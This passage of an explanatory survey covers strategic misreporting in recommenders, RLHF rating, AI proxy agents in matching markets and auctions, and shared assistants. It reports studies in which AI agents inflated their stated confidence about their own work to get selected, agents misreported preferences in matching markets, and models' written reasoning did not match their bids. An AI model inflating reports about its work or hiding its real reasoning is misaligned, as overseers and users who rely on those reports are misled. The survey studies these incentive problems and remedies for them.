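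Fickinger and colleagues argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where profanity has consequences. That is plausible, but the deterrent in their theorem is different. A cook who misleads the robot by making a dish they dislike suffers because the demonstration is false, whereas an employee who posts something offensive gets into trouble whether or not they mean it. Fear of that trouble can also keep people from expressing sincere but unpopular views.

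### People who train their own feeds

Recommendation systems, which choose songs, videos or posts for each user, provide better evidence of how people behave when a machine learns from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analyzed how 657 people used it. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, but participants received different information about the algorithm. In a five-minute session, people told that it gave more weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that it gave more weight to listening time. People who expected personal recommendations at the end also rated 3.6 more songs than those who thought the study was about the general public's taste.

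When asked, about 47% of participants described steering the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely between runs. One participant had given a song a thumbs-up to hear similar bands, and wrote, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". The rating misrepresented the participant's opinion of the song but gave the platform useful information about their taste. Much of this behavior resembles the teaching in the one-person assistance game more than an attempt to take something from others.

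*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues instead that most users pick what they like best at the moment, since few would make the mental effort to manipulate such a complex system. The experiment suggests that simple forms of steering take little effort. But the experimenters told participants what the algorithm tracked, which platforms rarely do, and did not test whether steering improved anyone's recommendations. If steering is common, platforms can misread their own data. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) points out that people's reactions to a recommendation may depend on the algorithm behind it. A rise in likes after a change to the algorithm might mean that users are pleased, or that they are working harder to correct their feeds.

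Users may give up content they enjoy to steer a recommender, even when its objective matches theirs exactly. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports that nearly 60% of surveyed TikTok users said they deliberately shaped their feeds. The paper then models a recommender that infers which group new users belong to from what they choose. Members of a minority like both niche videos and mainstream ones that everybody enjoys. If they watch the mainstream videos and happen to see few niche ones, the recommender may place them in the majority and stop showing them niche videos. When they care enough about future recommendations, they therefore skip mainstream videos they would have enjoyed.

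This makes the minority's tastes look more extreme than they are, which can lead the recommender to misclassify other members who behave normally. The platform can counter this by promising not to learn from content that almost everyone likes. Buttons for seeing more or less of something also help, because people can use them without giving up a video they want to watch.

Steering is harder when the platform has a different goal, such as maximizing viewing time. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who can decide whether to start watching but not when they will stop. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for 30 minutes on average and more worthwhile ones for 10. For worthwhile videos to bring the platform more viewing time, the user has to refuse more than two thirds of the tempting ones, giving up some immediate pleasure each time.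 Shirali proves that this is worth doing only for users who look far enough ahead. Users with less foresight end up watching what suits the platform. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, considerably reduces the foresight users need.

Although each user has a separate feed, recommenders use one person's behavior to predict what others will like. Some people exploit this. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports a survey of 100 Americans, of whom 68 had interacted with content to steer their own feeds and 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Most of those who interacted with content to influence others' feeds wanted to promote creators or causes they supported.

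Such misreports can make some people better off without hurting anyone. Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in its data, so it misses a minority's taste and recommends popular items to everyone. If enough majority users overrate a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to detect, and the minority gets recommendations it likes. But if the majority users exaggerate too much, the recommender will classify them as members of the minority and change their feeds too.

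Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained one recommender on readers' real choices and others on data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books had added niche titles. The campaign significantly improved recommendations for the niche readers it was meant to help and hardly affected overall accuracy. But bots and organized groups of hostile reviewers can use the same influence to push content on people who don't want it, or to hide content from people who do.

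## Language models trained on the ratings of people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to shape a language model's behavior. Raters compare two responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores responses. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The finished model's behavior is a shared decision, like the household robot's routine, so raters who disagree about how cautious medical answers should be will each try to move the model toward their own view. This section covers raters who will be affected by the model's behavior, because a contractor who never uses the model may rate carelessly but has little reason to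 slant the ratings.

### One rater against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each response by d features, such as how detailed or how warm it is. Each of k raters has a personal weight for every feature and values a response at the weighted sum of its features. Each rater compares n pairs of responses chosen by the developer, who estimates the rater's weights from the answers. A rater misreports by answering as if their weights were different.

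Suppose response A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while response B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. Mia cares only about detail and Sam only about warmth. The developer wants the response with the highest total value.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Mia | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to Sam | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1.0** | 0.75 |
| Value to Mia if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
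| Total if Mia pretends | 0.5 | **0.75** |

Mia gains 0.25 by pretending to dislike warmth, and Sam loses everything. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the value to whoever is worst off. If Sam cares equally about detail and warmth, A is worth 0.5 to each of them, while B is worth 0.75 to Mia and 0.375 to Sam. With honest ratings, the method picks A. If Mia lies, A seems worthless to her, so the method picks B.

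One rater can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten raters value response A at 0.1 each and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. Response B also rhymes, but none of the raters care about rhyme. If the eleventh rater falsely claims to like rhyme enough to value B at slightly more than 1, B wins, and the total value falls from 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

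This example works because a single person can claim to care as much as ten others combined. The developer could prevent that by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall strength, but this would ignore real differences in how much people care. Rescaling also would not stop Mia, because her pretended value for B would shrink to 0.53 and still exceed Sam's 0.5 for A.

### What any strategy-proof method must give up

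Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that for every strategy-proof method, there are cases where it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible social welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof treats training as an election. Each response has its own feature, so raters' weights can express any ranking. All raters value their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and the rest at close to 0. A strategy-proof training method is then a strategy-proof voting rule, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

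Suppose there are ten raters and the method makes one of them a dictator. The dictator likes A best and B second, while the other nine like B best and A least. The method picks A, which has a total value of about 1, when B would have been worth almost 10. A method that can only pick between two fixed responses avoids dictatorship, but both responses may be nearly worthless to everyone.

Lotteries do no better, because a compromise can still win only by luck. If the ten raters have ten different favorites but share a second choice, letting a rater picked at random decide yields a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would yield almost 10. Adding votes between two responses fixed in advance seldom helps if hundreds of responses could have been the compromise.

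If nobody values a response below zero, the bound can't be made any lower, because letting a randomly drawn rater choose gives each of the k raters a 1/k chance of getting their favorite. This guarantees at least 1/k of the best total on average. The guarantee doesn't hold when responses can harm people. If nine raters prefer A to B by 1 point each and a tenth prefers B by 20, a randomly drawn rater picks A nine times out of ten, even though B has the higher total. On average, this gives a lower total than tossing a coin.

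These cases show what could go wrong, but they require an unusual pattern of preferences, so they don't establish how often it happens. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used real choices to estimate the typical loss. They fitted weights to each participant's answers in four datasets, then calculated the result of letting a randomly drawn participant decide each question. The table gives the share of the best possible gain over coin-tossing that this rule loses.

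| What participants judged | Average majority on a question | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 83% | 15.7% |
| Which language model response is better | 80% | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 76% | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in a crash | 71% | 41.8% |

The language model data came from 2,387 people. In the worst case, a strategy-proof method with that many raters would keep about 0.04% of the best welfare, but drawing a rater at random kept 74% in this data. Losing 26% is still substantial, and the loss grows as people disagree more. The figures are approximate because the fitted weights predicted only about three quarters of people's other choices between responses.

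### Medians and means

A median can do better than a lottery when the median's conditions hold. Suppose three raters want a model's caution set at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows what happens when the third rater changes their report.

| Third rater reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

As with the robot's cleaning time, the third rater can move the mean exactly where they want it by misreporting, but can only move the median further from that point.

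Taking the median weight for each feature isn't always safe when there are several features. Suppose a model can be detailed or warm, but not both, and the developer picks whichever has the higher median weight.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sam | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lee | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Honest reports make the model warm. If Mia reports a weight of 1 on detail, the median for detail rises to 0.8 and the model becomes detailed, as she prefers.

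Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the developer can set every feature independently of the others. Geometrically, the average features of the available *policies* (ways for the model to behave) fill a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative, regardless of the weight's size. Taking the median therefore amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature should be higher or lower, and voters cannot gain by misreporting when there are only two options. The election behind the 1/k bound violates the assumption because choosing one response there means giving up the features of all the others.

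### The pessimistic median

The developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues' full method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, allows for errors in those estimates.

1. Find the weights that make each rater's choices most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Mark out a region around each estimate that very probably contains the rater's true weights.
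3. Pick one point from each region and take the median for each feature. Consider every set of medians that can arise in this way.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the least favorable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The first guarantee limits what a rater can gain by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i gains at most

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

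where C is a constant and κᵢ is large when the pairs that the rater compared reveal little about some of the available policies. Some gain remains possible because estimation errors can put a weak preference on the wrong side of zero, and exaggerating makes that less likely. Halving the limit takes about four times as many comparisons per rater.

The second guarantee concerns social welfare, measured here as the average over raters. If everyone is honest, it falls short of the best possible level by at most

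C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds if raters use any strategy that is never worse than another, since such strategies may inflate a weight but never reverse its sign. The first term is the cost of using a median in place of a mean, and the second comes from estimation error. The second term grows with the number of raters, so doubling that number takes about four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the term from growing.

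The first term is too optimistic when opinions are lopsided. The proof assumes that the median of a large group is close to its mean, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of raters give caution a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of +3. The mean is +0.6, so more caution would raise social welfare, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. The method therefore follows the majority, even though the minority has much stronger preferences.

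The box assumption is also hard to satisfy for language models, because a response can't be both thorough and very short, and more cautious responses are often less helpful. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test their method in experiments, so it is unclear how much of its protection against misreporting remains when features conflict.

### When ordinary training is safe

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices without estimating each rater's weights, and Wojtowicz and colleagues find that it can be strategy-proof. In their model, every question has two possible answers, and the trained model chooses between them with some randomness. On average, the trained model affects people's welfare as if it picked a rater at random for each question and copied that rater's choice. If raters always choose one of the two answers and can express nothing else, they do best to choose the one they really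 prefer.

Honest rating is no longer a rater's best strategy if choices also reveal how strongly raters feel. Standard models of RLHF assume that people choose somewhat at random, and more consistently when one answer is much better. Someone who slightly prefers an answer might pick it 60% of the time. With ten raters, picking it every time would raise the model's chance of giving that answer by about 4 percentage points, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains by exaggerating in this way. It is less clear whether this counts as lying, because a rater who is asked which answer is better and always picks the one they prefer has answered truthfully, even though their choices hide how weak the preference is.

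These results depend on the model choosing between two answers and keeping some randomness. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes RLHF that always produces the response with the highest reward. With many possible responses, this is equivalent to a Borda count, in which each rater gives a response one point for every other response they rank below it. Raters can then help their favorite by falsely ranking its closest rival last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends replacing such averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate.

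Kim and colleagues propose a rule that finds, for each response, the share of raters who prefer it to its toughest competitor. The model then gives each response with a probability proportional to that share. If raters with the same favorite make up a fraction w of all raters, they can't raise its probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting together. This is weak protection against small coalitions, since a tenth of the raters could in principle raise their favorite's probability to 55%.

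In a simulation based on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, misreporting by one such coalition raised the probability that its favorite was chosen by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, and by 0.09 points under a version of the new rule that leans somewhat more towards majority favorites. However, the proportional rule makes less popular choices. Its recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in about 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF.

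Kim and colleagues computed these misreports, and Wojtowicz and colleagues assumed their participants chose honestly. No experiment appears to have given human raters a stake in a language model's behavior and tested whether they misreport to change it. The closest evidence is the music player experiment, in which people rated more songs when they expected the ratings to shape their own recommendations.

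### Paying raters

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without a median. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to adapt Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments to language models. In the first example, Mia's lie would bring her a response worth 0.75, but she would owe the 0.5 that Sam loses. That would leave her with 0.25, less than the 0.5 she gets by being honest. A developer using this method would have to charge raters for changing the outcome, but raters normally expect to be paid.

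Other schemes pay raters for careful work. The developer can mix in questions with known answers, the approach named in the title of *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). For matters of opinion, the developer can pay two raters when their answers agree. A more refined scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks raters to predict what others will say and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, proposes a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement to encourage both effort and honesty, but does not yet prove that it does so.

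Such bonuses work better against careless rating than against strategic rating, because someone who badly wants the model to change may be willing to lose a small bonus. Simple payments for agreement also give people with unusual views a reason to copy the majority, which hides disagreement the developer needs to know about.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, reward raters with influence instead of money. In their main example, drivers report how likely it is that a road is congested, and a navigation company trains its model on a weighted average of the reports. The company later checks the reports against road sensors and adjusts each driver's weight according to their accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that drivers do best by reporting honestly. Over T rounds, the total extra error compared with following the most accurate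 driver grows in proportion to √T. If the company used the median report instead, that error could grow in proportion to T, because the median never gives the best-informed driver more say. This does not count against using medians for preferences, since nothing comparable to a road sensor can settle how cautious a model should be.

### One reward for each group

Pooled ratings can leave minorities with little influence. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups, and that prompting them to take a group's perspective does not fully correct the mismatch. The choice of raters also affects the finished model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's.

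Some developers therefore learn preferences separately for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models for particular countries and removes ratings on which a country's raters agree with a global reward model. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) judges each response against the rewards of its own preference group, so that the majority's ratings do not dominate. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted four models to 13 demographic groups with three methods and found that, for the same training budget, the models matched some groups' opinions much better than others'. The adaptation also changed how readily the models agreed with users regardless of the facts, and this change varied by group.

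If each group gets its own version of the model, the groups no longer compete, though people within a group still do. Users who misstate their group mostly end up with a model trained for somebody else. But if one model must serve every group, people can gain by misstating theirs. Suppose eight raters in group A want caution set at 0.2 and two raters in group B want it at 0.8. A developer who wants to do as well as possible by the worse-off group sets it at 0.5, halfway between the two group averages.

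| What one member of group A does | Group A's average | Group B's average | Model's caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reports 0 instead of 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.8 | 0.4875 |
| Reports 0.2 but claims to belong to group B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Lying about one's group moves the model eight times as far as lying about one's preference, because each person has more influence in a small group. Using the median within each group would stop a single impostor in this example, but three impostors would outnumber the two real members.

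Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, falsely claimed a required demographic background, experience or device to get better-paid tasks. These workers wanted money rather than influence over a model, but developers would rely on the same kind of unverified answers to decide which group each person's ratings count toward. Kim and colleagues point out that most group methods assume the developer already knows which group each person belongs to. Their own rule uses only the ratings, so people can't lie about their membership, but they can still rate as members of another group would.

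Protection can also apply to individuals. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximizing total welfare subject to a floor for each person or group. The floor could be, for example, the welfare they would get from a model that answers at random. In the language model data, some people fell below that level under ordinary RLHF, under random drawing, and even when total welfare was maximized. A floor gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it, and in these data a small number of people accounted for most of the welfare that everyone else lost as a result. Raters who know about the floor have a reason to exaggerate how much a response would hurt them, as Mia did when she pretended to dislike warmth.

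## AI agents that submit preferences on a person's behalf

A person who doesn't want to rank schools or bid in auctions can use a *proxy*, an AI agent that reports or negotiates for them. The language model that compared schedules on each student's behalf was a simple proxy, though it couldn't gain anything by answering falsely because seats were unlimited. When seats are scarce, proxies could make misreporting rarer or more common. Many people misreport under strategy-proof rules because they don't realize that lying can't help them, and a capable proxy could avoid that mistake. Under other rules, it could find advantageous lies that most people would miss.

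### Recognizing that honesty is safe

Older language models made mistakes even when honesty was the best strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B play the students in markets with four students and four single-seat schools. Under deferred acceptance, the models put 1% to 8% of school pairs in the wrong order, with an average of 4.2%. A list of four schools contains six pairs, so the average is about one wrongly ordered pair in every four lists.

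The error fell to 0.2%, or about one pair in 80 lists, when the prompt briefly explained that a rejection only sends the student on to the next school. Prompts to plan through the rounds or to think about the other students made play worse overall. Human participants hardly changed their behavior when researchers described deferred acceptance in a way that made it clearer that honest ranking is safe, so AI proxies may be easier to advise than people.

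The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. Zhu and colleagues also tested second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best bid is one's true value. Telling the models that their bid determines whether they win but not what they pay reduced their average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Yet none of the 600 plans the models wrote before bidding mentioned this. The most common plan in these auctions was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. A person therefore has to check what a proxy submits to find out whether it reports honestly.

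More capable models were already close to truthful without such help. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes when bidders had private values. Most of the other models bid too low in second-price auctions, where people tend to bid too high.

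### Proxies in a matching market

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared five assignment rules in markets where five AI agents competed for five places. They used five sets of preferences and priorities, and described each market as job hunting, high school admissions or nursery allocation. They ran every combination 100 times with GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning off, and 100 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent knew the rule and everyone's preferences and priorities.

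Three of the five markets came from Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten's experiment with people. The first two rows of the table cover the two of these in which someone can gain by lying under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. The figures for random serial dictatorship cover all five markets, and the human figures beside them come from other experiments with different instructions.

| Rule | Strategy-proof | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
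|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The agents were more honest than people under all three rules. They were also more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, while people showed the opposite pattern. Hoshino and colleagues had expected the agents to exploit the adjusted version more than people did, and they did not. (The paper's appendix prints the same instructions for both versions. This is probably a slip, since the agents behaved differently under the two, but it makes the comparison harder to check.)

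A strategy-proof rule did not guarantee honesty. Under one such rule, top trading cycles, Gemini's honesty rate was often only 70–90%, generally lower than under the adjusted rule, which can be manipulated. GPT-5.2 was usually more honest under top trading cycles than under the adjusted rule. It was less honest in job markets than in school or nursery markets, although the preferences and rules were identical.

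Some agents named the rule or the best strategy under it in their written reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. Part of their honesty may therefore come from economics texts in their training data, and they might do worse under a rule that nobody has written about.

### Lies that worked and lies that backfired

Honesty was markedly lower under the Boston rule, and the agents that misreported most often usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. In one market, for example, five agents (students 1 to 5) compete for five places (schools A to E). Student 5 ranks the schools C, B, A, D, E. If everyone is honest, the other four students fill A, B, C and D in the first round, and student 5 gets E, their last choice. If student 5 lists D first, they get D because they have higher priority there than student 3. Student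 3, whose first choice was D, falls to E, also their last choice.

Lies under the adjusted rule are harder to find. In another of the markets, student 2 ranks the schools E, A, B, D, C and gets B by being honest. Student 2 can get E by moving D up to second place:

1. Student 5 has higher priority at E, so E rejects student 2, who then applies to D.
2. Student 2 has the highest priority at D and takes the seat from student 4, who moves to B.
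3. Student 4's provisional seat at D had kept out student 5, who likes D best. Since student 4 did not keep that seat, the rule deletes the application and starts again.
4. Student 5 now gets D, which leaves E free for student 2.

Student 2 moves from third choice to first, while student 4 drops from first to second. But if student 5 lists E ahead of D, the lie leaves student 2 at D, the fourth choice, when an honest list would still have secured B.

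The agents often misjudged such cases. Under the adjusted rule, few gained by misreporting, and many got a worse place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rule or had reasoned themselves into an overcomplicated strategy.

It is uncertain how far these honesty rates apply to real proxies. Complete information makes lying easier, because both of the lies above depend on knowing other students' preferences and priorities, and a real proxy would seldom have that information. But neither model is current, and GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning. A stronger proxy might reliably find the lie under the adjusted rule, and could also be better at recognizing that lying is pointless under deferred acceptance.

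Proxies could also negotiate places among themselves. Hoshino and colleagues let agents on both sides of the market talk for up to 30 rounds. When the researchers paired agents at random for each conversation, no set of conditions produced stable outcomes more than 60% of the time. Deferred acceptance produced them at least 86% of the time. Agents that chose whom to approach did better than those paired at random, and in a few conditions they reached a stable outcome almost every time.

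### Agents that compete to be selected

An agent that reports a number instead of a ranking can lie much more simply, by stating a higher number. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of six AI agents that each found material for a web search. Each agent stated the probability that its material was relevant, and a coordinator used the two agents that stated the highest probabilities.

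In one experiment, researchers fixed each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents stated an average confidence 0.218 higher when selection brought a reward than when nothing was at stake. Of the agents that had been below the cutoff for selection, 95.8% moved above it. These agents were reporting on their own work, not anyone's preferences, but an agent that reports how urgently its user needs a machine would have the same incentive.

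A common remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the highest score, on average, when they state their true belief. Zhou and colleagues used the score 1 − (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the material proves relevant and 0 if not. Overstating one's belief by d lowers the expected score by d². Adding this score to the reward for selection reduced the rise in confidence to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents below the cutoff still moved above it. An agent just below the cutoff might need to overstate its belief by only 0.05 to gain a selection reward of 1, and doing so lowers its expected score by just 0.0025.

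Their proposed rule removes this temptation in three steps.

1. It subtracts whatever benefit the agent gets from being selected.
2. It charges the agent a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment for displacing others, based on their reports.
3. It checks the material of randomly chosen agents, whether or not the coordinator selected them. An agent that it checks earns the proper score, plus a credit if the coordinator used its material and the material was relevant. The rule divides these rewards by the probability of a check, so that rarer checks leave the average reward unchanged.

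Suppose there is one place, worth 1. An agent believes its material has a 0.6 chance of being relevant, and its rival states 0.7. The table gives the agent's expected payoff.

| Scheme | States 0.6 (honest) | States 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for selection only | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for selection plus proper score | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| Audited rule | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Under the audited rule, an agent that states 0.8 wins the place and expects a credit of 0.6, but pays 0.7 for displacing its rival. Its expected score also falls from 0.76 to 0.72. As with any Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, the agent can't gain by winning a place that an honest report would have left to its rival. Because the score is proper, the truth has a higher expected score than any other report that leads to the same selection.

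Zhou and colleagues did not test whether language models recognize this unaided. They gave the agents a calculator showing the expected payoff from each possible report and let them decide what to report. The table also includes a simpler rule that cancels the benefit of selection and pays the proper score but omits the charge for displacing others.

| Rule, with calculator | Average gap between stated and initial confidence | Agents that moved above the cutoff |
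|---|---|---|
| Reward for selection plus proper score | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Simpler rule | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited rule | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Without the calculator, 51.6% of agents had moved above the cutoff under the ordinary score. The two tests differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that helping agents calculate payoffs makes them more dishonest under a flawed rule and more honest under a sound one.

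In theory, the simpler rule also gives agents no reason to misreport, and here it kept their reports slightly closer to the truth. The charge for displacing others matters more when agents estimate their payoffs imprecisely. In simulations with moderate errors, reports changed who was selected in 11.2% of cases under the audited rule and 18.6% under the simpler one.

Both rules require the allocator to know exactly how much selection is worth to an agent. In simulations, when this estimate was off by 5%, the audited rule reproduced the honest selection in only 46.5% of cases, and the simpler rule in about 15%. Rare checks also make payments erratic, because the few agents checked receive very large rewards. Proxies face a more basic obstacle, since an audit can establish whether a document was relevant, but not how much a person wanted a place at a school.

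### Honesty toward one's own proxy

A proxy can report a person's preferences honestly only if it knows what they are, and the person may have a reason to mislead it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives an exact condition, which is that honesty toward the proxy is best for the person exactly when no other description would get the proxy to take an action that is better for them.

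Let π(t) be the action the proxy takes when the person describes their preferences as t, let θ be their true preferences, and let U be their expected benefit. The most they can gain by lying is the highest value of U(π(t)) over all possible descriptions t, minus U(π(θ)). Choosing a description amounts to choosing from the menu of actions the proxy can take, so this gain is the difference in expected benefit between the best action on the menu and the one an honest description produces. Dube calls this difference *within-range regret*. It is zero exactly when an honest description produces the best action on the menu.

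Suppose Mia values an item at 200 in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. Her only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. One proxy bids whatever value she reports to it, and another bids half of that. The table shows Mia's expected profit for three values she might report to her proxy.

| Proxy and auction | Says 100 | Says 200 (honest) | Says 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
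| Bids the stated value, first-price | **33.3** | 0 | −200 |
| Bids the stated value, second-price | 50 | **66.7** | 50 |
| Bids half the stated value, first-price | 25 | **33.3** | 0 |
| Bids half the stated value, second-price | 29.2 | 50 | **66.7** |

In the first row, Mia makes no profit if she bids honestly, because she pays her full value of 200 whenever she wins. If she bids 100, she wins a third of the time and makes a profit of 100 each time she wins. The proxy that halves her stated value lowers her bid to 100 for her, so she can be honest with it in a first-price auction. In a second-price auction, the same proxy bids too low, so she has to tell it twice her true value.

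A strategy-proof allocation rule doesn't guarantee that it is in people's interest to be honest with their proxies, the AI agents that submit preferences for them. Suppose a proxy always swaps the first two schools on the list it receives, then submits the result to a school district that uses deferred acceptance. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should tell the proxy B, A, C. The proxy then submits A, B, C, so the district receives the person's true ranking only because the person misreported it to the proxy.

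A proxy can also meet this condition and still perform badly. If a proxy bids 10 whatever Mia says, she has no reason to lie to it, but it would rarely win. Dube used 60,000 randomly generated games to compare a proxy's shortfall from the best action available to anyone with the possible gain from misleading the proxy. The gain was smaller than the shortfall in 58% of cases, and in the rest the right lie could recover the entire shortfall.

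Current language models can meet the condition in simple auctions. Dube told 25 commercial models to maximize a client's expected profit in the first-price auction above, and gave each model 25 different client values. Seventeen made the best bid for the client every time, which was half the stated value, capped at the rival's maximum of 300. Some smaller models bid too high or too low. The models had clear instructions and a single rival that followed a simple pattern, so the result is only weak evidence of how proxies would perform in more complicated markets.

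The usual advice about when to be honest in an auction can reverse when people bid through agents that learn from experience. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied agents that adjust their bids over many auctions to minimize regret, meaning how much better they could have done by sticking to one bid. Users of such agents do best to report their true value to them in first-price auctions, but can gain by misstating it in second-price ones. People therefore need to know how their agent behaves as well as how the auction works.

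Users may not be able to tell whether honest instructions to a proxy serve them best, especially if the platform that runs the auction also supplies the proxy and profits from higher bids. Someone with access to the proxy can test Dube's condition by trying many descriptions, recording the resulting actions and estimating how much a user would gain by lying. The estimate applies only to the version tested, so a model update could put honest users at a disadvantage without their noticing.

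## One AI assistant dividing a budget or a calendar among many users

The members of a group can share one assistant that receives every request and decides who gets what, instead of each using a proxy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four settings. Either a single agent, the *coordinator*, served all users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could usually message one another.

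- **Token budget:** 4 to 16 researchers want a language model to work on their jobs overnight, but their shared budget of output tokens (the units of text a model produces) is too small for all of them.
- **Merge queue:** Four programmers want to get corrections into a shared codebase before a release, and the test machines can't check them all in time.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. The clinic has to move a routine appointment for each of them and rebook the patient it displaces.
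- **Personal assistant:** Groups share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one member has a particular request.

The table compares the coordinator with teams whose agents could communicate, for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The clinic rows show the share of urgent patients booked in time without stranding a displaced patient.

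| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the personal assistant setting, the coordinator honored the particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

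Agents in large teams often did nothing. With the token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. With this lead, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, whose only guidance on priorities was "Do your best for everyone". In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised the teams' success to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, compared with 84% and 74% for coordinators without those instructions. Much of the coordinator's advantage therefore seems to come from having someone clearly responsible for setting priorities.

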